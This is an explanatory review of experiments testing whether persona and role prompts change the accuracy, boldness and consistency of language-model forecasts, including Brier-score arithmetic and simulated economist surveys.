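# Whether role prompts change the accuracy and stability of language-model forecasts, and how to test it

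## Role prompts, probability forecasts and how they are scored

A role prompt is text that gives a large language model a part to play, such as an economist, a risk manager or a German tutor, before it answers a question. The part, whether a character or a profession, is the persona. People who want forecasts from a model often start with a role prompt, hoping that a model given an expert's job title will forecast more like an expert. Whether they are right depends partly on what one measures, because the usual accuracy scores detect only some of the ways a role can change a set of forecasts.

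### System prompts and the roles in them

Before users type any messages, the company running a chat product gives the language model a system prompt. These instructions last for the whole conversation and take precedence over what users ask. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of 407 system prompts from 62 vendors, reports that they usually cover the assistant's identity, its tools, its output format and when it should refuse. Some products also let users write a system prompt. OpenAI's custom GPTs are the best-known example, though the platform's own rules still take precedence over anything the user writes.

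A system prompt for a forecasting tool might read: "You are a central bank economist. Give the probability of each event as a percentage." The first sentence is the role prompt. The second states the task, which the tool would need with any persona or none. When a user asks whether euro-area inflation will exceed 2% in March, the model replies with a percentage. The question still makes sense without the role prompt, so anyone can ask it with and without that sentence and compare the answers.

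An expert role, such as "central bank economist", implies competence in a field and no particular leaning. Other roles are stance-bearing, meaning the job itself implies a leaning. A short seller, for example, profits when prices fall and so has a reason to look for bad news, and a model playing one may do the same. The concern with these roles, unlike expert roles, is that users may get a slant they didn't ask for.

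Developers assign roles to fit a model's answers to their product, as *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) explains. Occupations are especially common, partly because many systems that run several models together give each one a job. In two small open models, the same researchers compared internal activity under an occupational role prompt with activity under the default prompt on the same question. The difference was stable from run to run and distinct for each occupation, even for a mergers lawyer and a professor of corporate law. It also persisted on questions outside the occupation, where the written answers showed the role only faintly. So a role can alter a model's processing without visibly altering its prose, at least in models of that size. These results don't establish whether a role also alters a number at the end of the answer.

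Sampedro Mazon and colleagues report that over 90% of the system prompts in one collection contain role and identity instructions. They cite *Who Controls the Conversation?*, for which Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) collected 1,309 system prompts from company publications and public repositories and automatically scored each one for seven topics.

The figure shows only that nearly every prompt in the sample gives the model some identity. The number that give it a profession is unknown, because the topic covers any instruction about who the AI is, and "helpful assistant" counts just as "tax lawyer" would. The sample also draws 1,107 prompts from a single collection of custom GPTs, each built for one narrow job. Role text makes up over 40% of the sentence-level segments in those single-purpose prompts, against over 25% in the prompts of general products. Neumann and colleagues call the sample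 indicative rather than exhaustive.

### The baseline often has a role too

Forecasting researchers, like product developers, often use role prompts. The benchmark *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) includes a prompt that begins "You are an expert forecasting agent" and then asks the model to reason like a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Benjamin Wilson tested automatic prompt improvement at the forecasting platform Metaculus, and even his control prompt began with the persona "You are a professional forecaster interviewing for a job."

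Because the Metaculus control prompt already includes a persona, comparing it with an economist persona doesn't show the effect of adding a role. Prompts can also combine a role with other instructions. The prompt in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) casts the model as a superforecaster, then explains how forecasts are scored and tells the model to aim for a good score. If forecasts improve under that prompt, the improvement could come from the persona or from the explanation of scoring.

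A cleaner comparison needs a task-general baseline, which is a prompt that states the forecasting task and the answer format but assigns no persona. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) uses a control prompt of this kind. It asks for a probability between 0% and 100%, gives a one-line answer format, and then presents the question. Most of the paper's 37 other prompts add a sentence or two to the control prompt, so a difference in the forecasts is evidence that the added words had an effect.

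### Two kinds of forecast and their scores

A point forecast is a single number for a quantity, such as 2.4% for next year's inflation. A probability forecast gives the chance of an event that will either happen or not, such as a 30% chance of an interest-rate cut by June. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), treats the two as versions of one problem, which is to predict something nobody has yet observed using only information available before the forecast is made.

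Language models have become good at forecasting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots on Metaculus by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, a statistical tie. A year earlier, the gap was about 20 points. Four of the professionals still outscored every individual bot. On another benchmark, models probably now match the best human forecasters, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026).

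A common score for point forecasts is the mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between the forecast and the realised value. Suppose a model forecasts inflation of 2.4% and 3.1% for two countries, and the realised values are 3.0% and 2.9%. The gaps are 0.6 and 0.2 percentage points, so the mean absolute error is 0.4 points.

For probability forecasts the standard choice is the Brier score. Write the forecast as a fraction between 0 and 1, write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, square the difference, and average over all the questions:

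Brier score = mean of (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25 (Levy 2025, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*). The table gives a worked example with four invented questions, first with a baseline prompt and then with a role prompt.

| Event | Outcome | Baseline forecast | Squared error | Forecast with role | Squared error |
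|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | happened | 80% | 0.04 | 90% | 0.01 |
| B | did not happen | 30% | 0.09 | 20% | 0.04 |
| C | did not happen | 60% | 0.36 | 70% | 0.49 |
| D | did not happen | 40% | 0.16 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Mean | | 52.5% | 0.1625 | 52.5% | 0.1575 |

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster does best on average by stating the probability they believe. If an event has a true probability q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals q.

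Levy illustrates this with the roll of a die. The right forecast for a six is 1/6, which has an expected score of about 0.139. Someone who forecasts 0% will score better on five rolls out of six, but so badly when a six comes up that they have a worse average of 0.167. One or a few outcomes can therefore favour the worse forecaster.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. One question is not enough to check calibration. Calibration alone also does not make a forecast good, because a forecaster who gives every question the long-run average frequency will be calibrated but nearly useless. Forecasts should also be sharp, meaning close to 0% or 100% where the evidence allows. Xu and colleagues describe the aim as sharpness subject to calibration, and the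 Brier score reflects both.

### Four things a role may change

When people say that a persona "changes the forecast" they may have any of four effects in mind.

The first is the average forecast. A cheerful persona might raise the probability of every good outcome by a few points, which would show up in the mean over all questions. The second is accuracy, measured by the Brier score or mean absolute error once the outcomes are known. The third is extremeness, which is how far forecasts are from 50% in either direction. The fourth is repeatability, which is how closely a model's answers agree when it is given the same prompt again. A role could make a model more or less consistent from run to run without changing the other three, so a comparison with one answer per prompt can mistake run-to-run noise for an effect of the role.

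A role can easily have one of these effects without the others. In the table, the role leaves the average forecast at exactly 52.5% and improves the Brier score by only 0.005, yet it moves every forecast by 10 points and increases the average distance from 50% from 17.5 to 27.5 points. Real prompts can do something similar. In experiments by Schoenegger and colleagues, a short superforecaster persona left the mean forecast unchanged while the average distance from 50% grew from 13.4 to 17.1 points.

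The role changed the decision for someone who would buy insurance against event B at a probability of 25% or above. A reader who saw only the two means and the two Brier scores would conclude that the role had almost no effect.

### Why accuracy can hold steady while forecasts move

The forecast shift is the change in a forecast on the same question when only the role prompt changes. Call it d, and keep p for the baseline forecast and o for the outcome. With the role, the forecast becomes p + d, and its squared error is

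(p + d − o)² = (p − o)² + 2d(p − o) + d²

Now average over many questions. The first term on the right becomes the baseline's Brier score. The last becomes the mean of the squared shifts, which is never negative. Everything else depends on the middle term, the product of the shift and the baseline's error. If the role pulls forecasts down where the baseline was too high and pushes them up where it was too low, the middle term is negative and the role may improve accuracy. If the shifts are unrelated to the errors, the positive and negative products cancel on average, leaving

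expected Brier score with the role = baseline Brier score + mean of d²

Random shifts of 5 points on every question therefore add 0.05², or 0.0025, to the average squared error, and random shifts of 10 points add 0.01. For example, if the baseline forecast is 60% and the event happens, the squared error is 0.16. A role that moves the forecast to 70% lowers the error to 0.09, and one that moves it to 50% raises the error to 0.25. The average of those two errors is 0.17, which is 0.01 higher than the baseline error.

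The assumption that a role's changes to the forecasts are unrelated to the baseline's errors can fail in either direction. It holds when the baseline already makes the best use of what the model knows and the role adds no information, because the remaining errors are then luck, which no prompt wording can predict. It fails when the baseline has a systematic fault. Suppose events to which a model gives 70% happen 80% of the time. A persona that makes the model bolder and moves those forecasts to 80% improves their expected score by lowering it 0.01. Similarly, if the baseline's forecasts are consistently too low, an optimistic persona will look skilful for reasons that have nothing to do with expertise.

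The two terms can also offset each other. In the table, the middle term averages −0.015 and the squared shifts average 0.010, which gives the net improvement of 0.005. The offset can also be complete. Suppose the baseline is off by 40 points on every question in a large set, as in the 60% example, and a role moves each forecast by 10 points. If nine in sixteen of those moves go the right way, the average Brier score doesn't change, because the noise the role adds cancels the benefit of the little real information it contributes.

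All these quantities are small compared with the Brier scores. The four models in Schoenegger and colleagues' first study averaged between 0.208 and 0.227, so random 5-point shifts would worsen their scores by roughly 1%. The study compared each prompt with the control on 100 questions in four models, and its published estimates imply a standard error of about 0.0055 for each comparison. Random 5-point shifts would raise the score by 0.0025, which is less than half the standard error. Random 10-point shifts would raise it by 0.01, and a conventional significance test would still miss that more often than not, even before correcting for the number of prompts tested. A role could therefore move every forecast by 10 points and show no significant effect on accuracy.

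A few large shifts can worsen the average score about as much as many small ones, because the expected penalty for a random shift grows with the square of its size. A role that moves one forecast in ten by 30 points at random and leaves the rest unchanged adds 0.009 to the average penalty, almost as much as random 10-point shifts on every question. For a user who asks one of the affected questions, the expected added penalty is 0.09, ten times the average.

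Mean absolute error can be even less sensitive to random shifts between roles. Suppose inflation turns out to be 3.0% and the baseline forecast was 2.4%, an error of 0.6 percentage points. One role moves the forecast to 2.7% and another moves it to 2.1%. The errors are now 0.3 and 0.9, which still average 0.6. As long as random shifts are smaller than the baseline errors, they don't worsen this measure, however much the individual forecasts disagree.

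## Experiments on questions that later resolved

A researcher can test whether a role makes forecasts more accurate by asking a model about future events, with and without the role, and scoring both sets of answers once the outcomes are known. Schoenegger and colleagues, including the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran the most direct published test of this kind. Tetlock's research popularised the idea of superforecasters, and several of the prompts cast the model as one.

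### The superforecaster persona against a plain prompt

The first of their two studies tested 38 prompts on four models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. Each prompt was paired with the same 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, which collects questions from prediction markets, forecasting platforms and public data series. Examples included whether the company X would declare bankruptcy in 2024 and whether the average temperature at Clermont-Ferrand airport would be higher on 15 December than on 8 December. The questions resolved in December 2024, months after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers. The models also had no access to news or web search.

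The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to 0. They collected one answer for each combination of model, prompt and question. Of 15,200 planned forecasts, 419 were missing, mainly because of model refusals.

They preregistered two analyses, committing to them publicly in advance. Both start by subtracting the control prompt's squared error from another prompt's on the same question and model. The main analysis fits a mixed-effects model, which estimates an average effect for each prompt while allowing for differences between questions and between models. The simpler one averages the differences for each prompt and tests whether that average is zero. Both correct for testing many prompts at once.

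The short persona prompt begins "You are a highly accurate superforecaster, known for making well-calibrated predictions." The rest is almost the same as the control prompt, so comparing the two comes close to testing the role alone.

The second study used the same questions and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, which work through a problem in hidden text before they answer. It tested 18 longer prompts against the control. Some combined the better prompts from the first study, and others came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic prompt-writing tools or from earlier forecasting papers. One of these was a long persona prompt that begins "In this chat, you are a superforecaster". It also explains the Brier score, tells the model to start from how often similar events happen, asks for arguments on both sides and lists Tetlock's ten "commandments" of superforecasting. Even if this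 prompt had worked, the study could not have shown whether the persona or the other instructions were responsible.

### How large an effect the results allow

Neither persona had a statistically significant effect. In the main analysis, the short persona changed the Brier score by an estimated −0.001 (z = −0.213) and the long one by −0.002 (z = −0.444), where negative numbers mean better forecasts. The standard error is about 0.0055, so the approximate 95% intervals are −0.012 to +0.010 for the short persona and −0.013 to +0.008 for the long one. Taken at face value, these intervals exclude an improvement of more than about 6% of the models' average score.

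These estimates appear to be differences from the average of all the prompts, although the paper presents them as differences from the control prompt. Differences from an average add up to zero, and the 37 estimates in the first study add up to almost zero, as do the 18 in the second. The simple differences from control average about −0.005 in the first study and −0.008 in the second, because most of the added texts improved the score slightly.

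The simple differences are therefore the better guide to whether using a persona works better than using none. The table shows both sets of numbers for the persona prompts and a few other prompts. The intervals are calculated from the published standard deviations and numbers of forecasts.

| Prompt | Study | Main estimate | Simple difference from control | Approximate 95% interval for the simple difference |
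|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short superforecaster persona | 1 | −0.001 | −0.006 | −0.017 to +0.005 |
| Long superforecaster persona | 2 | −0.002 | −0.010 | −0.023 to +0.003 |
| "Expert superforecaster", told always to give a number | 2 | +0.006 | −0.002 | −0.012 to +0.008 |
| "Expert forecaster", written by Anthropic's tool | 2 | +0.006 | −0.001 | −0.014 to +0.011 |
| Reasons for and against, then "think like a superforecaster" | 2 | +0.004 | −0.004 | −0.017 to +0.010 |
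| Explanation of the Brier score, no persona | 1 | +0.006 | +0.002 | −0.008 to +0.011 |
| Repeat the question first, no persona | 1 | −0.006 | −0.011 | −0.020 to −0.001 |

On this reading, the short persona could have improved the Brier score by as much as 0.017, or about 8%, and the long one by as much as 0.023, or about 11%. Even the smaller gain would be substantial, because the four models in the first study averaged 0.216, only 0.034 better than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would score. A gain of 0.017 would have increased that advantage by half. The true intervals are probably somewhat wider, since the simple analysis treats four models' answers to the same question as independent.

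The results count against the idea that the role itself supplies expertise. The short persona improved the score by 0.006, less than asking the model to repeat the question (0.011) or telling it to take a deep breath (0.009), and neither of those instructions contains any forecasting knowledge.

### Bolder forecasts with the same accuracy

With the short persona, which told the model that it was well calibrated, forecasts were on average 17.1 points away from 50%, up from 13.4. That was the fifth-largest average distance among the 38 prompts, but accuracy hardly changed.

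The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how far individual forecasts moved, because larger shifts make the change in squared error vary more from question to question. With the short persona, that change had a standard deviation of 0.114, which implies a typical shift of about 12 percentage points if the size of the shifts is unrelated to the size of the errors.

For a prompt that merely prints the question twice, the standard deviation is 0.092, which by the same calculation implies typical shifts of about 10 points. Most of the movement under the persona may therefore have come from changing the text at all, rather than from the role. With only one answer per prompt, the researchers cannot separate these two effects or tell how much a forecast would have changed if they had sent the identical prompt again.

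Random shifts of 12 points should add about 0.015 to the Brier score, but the score did not get worse. A likely reason is that the control forecasts were also partly arbitrary. If every wording scatters a model's forecasts by the same amount around some underlying estimate, switching wordings replaces one set of random errors with another of equal size. Individual forecasts then move a lot without changing the average score.

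### Base rates and Bayesian reasoning

Two prompts without a persona did better than the superforecaster prompt. Both direct the model to the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. One includes the question "Out of 100 similar cases, in how many would the event occur?" and improved on the control by 0.019 in the simpler analysis. The other has the model give the historical frequency and then adjust it for the particular case, and it improved the score by 0.016. Both gains remained significant after correction for multiple tests in that analysis, but neither was significant in the main one.

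The gains may reflect lower forecasts more than better reasoning. These two prompts produced the lowest average forecasts of the 38, at 42.7% and 42.8%. If fewer than about 43% of the events happened, any prompt that lowered all forecasts would have had an advantage. In the second study, combining the two instructions lowered the average further, to 38.4%, but the improvement of 0.012 was no longer significant.

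The Bayesian prompt instructed the model to start with a prior probability and revise it after each new piece of information, much as good forecasters do. It made forecasts worse by 0.030 in the main analysis and 0.025 in the simpler one. Its forecasts were also the furthest from 50% in the study, at an average distance of 19.9 points. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without doing the underlying reasoning. Two other prompts did about as badly. One instructed the model to propose five answers and choose the best. The other, written by superforecasters, worked through conditional odds and made forecasts worse by 0.023 in the main analysis of the second study.

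The experiment detected the large harm from the Bayesian prompt, so it would very likely have detected a benefit from a superforecaster persona if that benefit had been as large.

### Limits of the experiment

The models are old by the standards of late 2026, and they had very little information. Nobody can say much about next week's temperature at a French airport without a weather forecast. On questions like that, the model has no evidence to interpret, so the best available answer is close to 50% whatever role the prompt assigns.

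Newer systems with web access do much better, though on different questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues generated 1,499 questions and scored forecasting agents once the outcomes were known, in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026). The agent based on Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, and the one based on GPT-5 had 0.149. A persona could affect such agents more, by changing what they search for and how they weigh what they find, or less, if a stronger model already does what the persona is supposed to encourage.

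The two studies also tested only skilled-forecaster personas, so each role describes competence at the task the control prompt already sets. The results don't show the effect of a role such as economist or epidemiologist, which might lead the model to draw on knowledge of that field, or short seller, which might bias its forecasts.

### Automated searches for better prompts

The researchers may have chosen poor wordings, and a computer can search for better ones. Benjamin Wilson's optimiser at Metaculus does this with a process modelled on evolution. It started from a control prompt and had other AI models draft 25 alternatives, which it scored on 112 training questions. It then altered and combined the five best to produce new candidates until it had tried 100. The best few were then tested on 230 new questions. Every prompt came with recent news articles.

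In these tests, a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0, and higher scores are better. A perfect score on the fresh questions would have been 38.8.

| Model | Control prompt | Best training prompt | Second-best training prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.4 | 0.4 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 21.5 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.3 | 16.3 | 18.1 |

The weakest model improved most, and the one that started strongest did slightly worse with its optimised prompts. Only the 18-point gain for GPT-4.1-nano is clearly larger than the margins of error. The two prompts that Wilson's optimiser found for GPT-4.1 beat the control on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini, but did worse than the control on two other companies' models, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. If role prompts behave the same way, a persona that helps one model may not help another.

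To avoid waiting for outcomes, Wilson treated the Metaculus community's forecast as the true probability of each event, so these numbers measure agreement with people more than foresight. A model that correctly disagreed with the community would have lost points. The gains also don't show the effect of adding a role, since the control prompt already had one. The best prompts for GPT-4.1 relied heavily on arguments between opposing teams.

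In a master's thesis at the University of Georgia, *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Self-Improve*, Kacholia (2025) tested whether models could improve their own prompts by learning from real outcomes. Nine models forecast 87 resolved Metaculus questions in batches of five or ten, using news articles from before each question opened. After each batch, each model received its forecasts, its Brier score and a summary of the outcomes, then rewrote its prompt. Kacholia compared the first and last prompts on 49 other questions.

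None of the models improved significantly. GPT-4o-mini's Brier score worsened by 0.061 with batches of five and 0.041 with batches of ten. Its rewritten prompts had moved nearly all its forecasts upward, by an average of 9 and 6 points respectively, although only about half of the events happened.

In the thesis, sensitivity to wording also varied by model and batch size. With batches of five, all 18 of GPT-4o-mini's rewritten prompts gave significantly different Brier scores from its original prompt. For o3-mini only one did, about as many as chance would produce. For GPT-4o, 12 of 18 differed significantly with small batches but none of nine did with larger ones, so these counts are unstable with 49 questions. Kacholia also found that models gave varying forecasts for an identical prompt at temperature 0, and therefore averaged five answers per question. The 38-prompt study used single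 answers, which probably contain some of the same noise.

### A superforecasting assistant for people

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chatbot's instructions matter when people consult it but make their own forecasts. In November 2023 they gave 991 people a chatbot to consult and asked them to forecast six numbers for the end of the year, including the dollar–rouble exchange rate and the number of migrants arriving in Europe across the Mediterranean.

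One group's assistant was GPT-4-Turbo with a long superforecaster prompt. Another group had the same model with a similarly structured prompt that told it to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, much weaker model that was told not to give forecasts.

When asked for forecasts directly, the superforecasting assistant was closer to the truth than the biased assistant on all six questions. For example, it overestimated migrant arrivals by 20%, while the biased assistant overestimated them by 471%. Accuracy differed far less between the people who used the two assistants. Average error was 24% lower than the control group's for people who used the superforecasting assistant and 28% lower for people who used the biased one, and the difference between these two groups was not significant.

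One question, about bitcoin's network hash rate, strongly influenced this result. The hash rate measures the computing power behind the currency, and many participants seem to have confused it with bitcoin's price. People with the biased assistant seem to have made that mistake less often, and their forecasts were much higher and so closer to the truth. Without that question, the superforecasting assistant reduced error by 41% and the biased one by 29%, a significant difference. The researchers excluded the question after seeing the data, and they say the finding needs replication.

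Neither percentage isolates the effect of a persona, because the control group had a different model as well as different instructions, and no group used GPT-4-Turbo with a plain forecasting prompt. The trial's closest test of instructions is its comparison of good advice with deliberately bad advice. Even in that comparison, people's own judgement seems to have offset much of the difference between the assistants.

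### Roles in the forecasting systems of 2026

No published experiment appears to have compared prompts with and without a persona on resolved questions using models released in 2026. The closest is *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026), which gives models an "experienced" or a "young" persona and has them forecast inflation from the same data.

Developers still use forecaster roles by default. The system prompt in *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents, opens with the same "expert forecasting agent" role as *Forecast-Dojo*. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), even the simple baseline begins "You are an expert superforecaster, familiar with the work of Tetlock and others." One of the prompts in the table of persona results above opens with the same sentence, and its measured benefit was 0.002.

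Interviews with people who build forecasting bots suggest why such defaults survive. *Programming Prescience* (Dhawka, Wilson and Head, 2026) reports interviews with 15 prize-winners from recent AI forecasting tournaments, whose standard template tells the bot to be a "professional forecaster". The builders mostly judged changes by reading their bots' output. Only two described testing a bot on past questions, which is expensive, and unreliable because search results can reveal what happened. One builder put the cost of a rigorous test at about $100, when even a successful bot might win only a few thousand dollars. Builders are therefore unlikely to pay to test a role prompt that is free to keep and does no visible harm.

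It is still possible to test current models precisely. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026), seven models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup under every combination of two prompts and three forecast times, with and without web search. One prompt asked for the most likely scoreline first, and the other asked for probabilities first. The difference in Brier score between the prompts was −0.0008, with a 95% interval from −0.0044 to +0.0029. That interval is about a third as wide as the one for the short superforecaster persona, even though this version of the score, which covers wins, draws and losses, has twice the range. Web search improved the score by 0.023.

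The order of the instructions still changed the models' predictions. When asked for probabilities first, the models predicted drawn scorelines 4 percentage points more often, with no detectable change in accuracy. Schröder and colleagues did not test a persona, but the same design could include one.

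## Economic forecasts with and without a persona

Researchers can use economic surveys to test economist personas, which the experiments on resolved questions did not include. Central banks have asked panels of economists for forecasts every quarter for decades, and a language model can fill in the same questionnaire in the role of each panellist. Two research teams, one studying the United States and the other the euro area, have simulated such surveys with and without persona descriptions.

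### Biographies of real forecasters

The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which about 40 economists from banks, consultancies and universities forecast the US economy. The published answers are anonymous, but the bank thanks most participants by name on its website. In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2024) used those names to look up each person's education, employer, job title, country of origin and social media presence. They then wrote a prompt for each panellist that begins "You are a participant on a panel of Survey of Professional Forecasters" and continues with the person's name and biography.

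The prompt also contains the economic data available at the time and the median forecasts from the survey's previous round. GPT-4o mini answered as each panellist for every quarter from 1999 to 2023, and the researchers scored the median of its answers. This median was often more accurate than the human panel's, usually by a little. Its mean absolute error for unemployment four quarters ahead was 0.91 percentage points, compared with 0.94 for the human median.

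To find out which inputs mattered, the researchers removed the biographies, then also the current data, and finally the past medians as well. The table shows each error divided by the error with the full prompt, so 1.14 means an error 14% larger.

| Removed from the prompt | Average of 22 series, current quarter | Average of 22 series, four quarters ahead | Real GDP, four quarters ahead | Consumer price inflation, four quarters ahead | Unemployment, four quarters ahead |
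|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Biographies and current data | 1.31 | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Biographies, current data and past medians | 8.88 | 2.52 | 1.53 | 1.13 | 1.10 |

Removing the biographies made little difference. Of the 44 ratios (22 series at two horizons), only five differ significantly from one at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about two. Still, 30 of the 44 are above one and 11 are below, which suggests a small real loss. The evidence is weaker than those counts imply because many of the series overlap. For example, real GDP and its seven components account for eight of the 22.

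One series, real consumer spending, also inflates the averages. The full prompt's average error for the current quarter was 1,393 billion dollars, against 91 billion for the human panel. Removing both the biographies and the data cut that error by 93%, so something was probably wrong with the data in the prompt. Without this series, the average ratios for removing the biographies would be 1.11 and 1.03. For current-quarter inflation, removing the biographies reduced the error by 10% for overall consumer prices and by 16% for the core measure, which excludes food and energy.

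The small average loss may not come from the personas. The full-prompt forecast is a median over dozens of answers, which contains less random error than a single answer. Hansen and colleagues do not state how many answers they collected with the generic prompt. If they collected fewer, the extra random error could explain part of the difference.

The generic prompt also keeps the opening sentence about being on the panel, so the comparison shows only what a biography adds to a bare expert role. The biographies were removed while the data and past medians were still in the prompt, so the results don't show whether a biography helps a model that has little other information.

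The jump to 8.88 in the last row is real, but its size varies widely by variable. The largest ratio, 66.25, is for inflation-adjusted federal spending. Without data, a model has to recall the dollar level of spending from memory, in the prices of the right base year. For rates that any economist knows roughly, such as inflation and unemployment, removing every input raised the error four quarters ahead by 10% to 13%, which is still several times the 2% increase from removing the biographies alone.

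### Thousands of personas and nearly one answer

In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) simulated the European Central Bank's survey with many more personas, none of them based on a real panellist. They started with PersonaHub, a public collection of about 370 million synthetic descriptions of people. They narrowed it to about 43,000 by searching for keywords and removing named individuals and near-duplicates. GPT-4o mini then selected the 2,368 descriptions that mentioned the euro area, engaged seriously with monetary policy and were neutral in tone.

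GPT-4o answered as each of these personas in 50 quarterly rounds, from early 2013 to the second quarter of 2025. It forecast inflation, core inflation, GDP growth and unemployment at four horizons. Each prompt contained recent data, the previous round's median forecasts and the full text of the bank's latest policy statement. For comparison, the researchers ran the prompt 100 times per round without a persona description.

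The descriptions had no detectable effect on accuracy. Iadisernia and Camassa compared median forecasts with and without personas for each combination of round, variable and horizon, and found an average difference in absolute error of 0.01 percentage points (p = 0.31). They also found no significant difference when they compared the whole distribution of errors (p = 0.28).

The personas also barely disagreed with one another. For current-year inflation, the standard deviation across personas was 0.030 percentage points in a typical round, compared with 0.164 among the human panellists. A standard deviation of 0.030 is what would result if nine personas in ten forecast 2.1% and the tenth forecast 2.2%. The interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the answers, was 0.200 points for the humans and zero for the personas, so at least half of the personas gave the same number.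 The contrast was greater at longer horizons. For long-term unemployment, the standard deviation was 0.582 points among the humans and 0.024 among the personas.

### How far the two studies disagree

Iadisernia and Camassa write that their result partly contrasts with that of Hansen and colleagues, who they say found "measurable drops in forecast accuracy" without personas. The introduction to Hansen and colleagues' study does list forecaster characteristics among the inputs key to accuracy, and gives as an example a 4% to 15% increase in the error for real GDP without them. But neither of those increases is statistically significant in the study's own table.

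Hansen and colleagues make a weaker claim elsewhere. In the main text, they describe only a slight loss of accuracy. In a summary on Horton's website, they write that removing the characteristics "modestly worsens performance", and in their slides for a November 2025 conference, they call the increase in errors slight.

The two studies' results are closer than their descriptions imply. Two per cent of the first study's error is about 0.02 percentage points for unemployment four quarters ahead and about 0.04 for inflation. The difference in the European study was 0.01, with a standard error of about 0.01. An effect of 0.02 points would be compatible with both studies.

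If a small difference remains, the personas might explain it. Hansen and colleagues gave the model the names of real economists, many of whom comment publicly on the economy. A name could prompt the model to draw on what that person has written about the outlook, which an invented biography cannot do. Neither study tested this explanation. The studies also used different models, countries and variables, any of which could produce a gap this small.

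### Anchoring on the previous round

Both prompts included the previous round's median forecasts, which may have pulled every persona towards the same number. The European prompt for the first quarter of 2013, for example, included a forecast of 1.8% inflation for both that year and the next. Professional forecasts usually change little in three months, so repeating those numbers with a small adjustment is a good strategy for any persona.

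A simple model shows how much disagreement this could hide. Suppose each persona has its own view v, the previous median is m, and the forecast puts weight w on the persona's view:

forecast = (1 − w)m + wv

The standard deviation across personas is then w times the standard deviation of their views. If their views varied as much as the human panellists' forecasts of current-year inflation (a standard deviation of 0.164 points) and w were 0.18, the forecasts would have a standard deviation of 0.030 points, the observed value. But personas with no views of their own would also produce a small spread, so the published numbers are consistent with both cases. Anchoring would likewise shrink the difference in accuracy between persona and no-persona runs, since both had the same medians to follow.

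The long-term forecasts fit this account. For inflation, GPT-4o tied with the human median in 84% of comparisons in rounds up to 2023, and the standard deviation across personas was only 0.009 points. But the European Central Bank aims for inflation of about 2%, and its policy statement was in the prompt, so a model could arrive at the same long-term forecast as the panel without copying it.

Neither study tested personas without past medians. Hansen and colleagues removed the medians only after removing the biographies. Iadisernia and Camassa kept the medians throughout and propose removing them in future work.

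Models that have to find their own information do not always stay close to a consensus. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), four models with web search estimated 16 US indicators every hour before their official release. Three direct tests found no evidence that the models copied the consensus of professional economists or the Federal Reserve's estimates.

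In a follow-up in July and August 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a plain prompt gave estimates that were too far from the consensus. They differed from it by an average of 0.97 times each indicator's usual surprise, while the official figures differed by only 0.62. The model scored −0.080 on a scale where the consensus scores zero and higher is better. A team of agents built on the same model, in which one agent checked another's work, differed from the consensus by only 0.26 and scored +0.020. Anchoring to the consensus can therefore improve accuracy, even though it makes differences between personas hard to detect in a survey simulation.

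### What the null result covers

The European study's accuracy test has a small inconsistency in its signs. Iadisernia and Camassa define the difference as the error with personas minus the error without, and report it as 0.01 with a t-statistic of −1.02. A t-statistic is the difference divided by its standard error, so the two should have the same sign. One sign must be wrong, so readers can't tell whether personas made the forecasts slightly less or slightly more accurate.

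The conclusion holds either way. The two numbers imply a standard error of about 0.01, so the approximate 95% interval extends 0.02 points on each side of the estimate. The effect could plausibly be as large as about 0.03 points in one direction or 0.01 in the other, or slightly larger if the published 0.01 was rounded down. An effect of 0.03 would be trivial compared with the average error of 0.95 points for next year's inflation, but it would matter more for current-year core inflation, where the average error was only 0.10.

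This test compares panel medians, so it could miss an effect if some personas raised forecasts and others lowered them. The small spread makes large effects of this kind unlikely in a typical round. The published figure is the median spread over all rounds, so it is weaker evidence about unusual rounds, such as those during the pandemic.

The findings are also limited to neutral experts who differ mainly in their research interests. The neutrality filter rejected any description that expressed an opinion, including that of a bank economist who was "optimistic about the potential for economic growth in the US". The experiment therefore did not test opinionated roles, which are the most likely to change a forecast.

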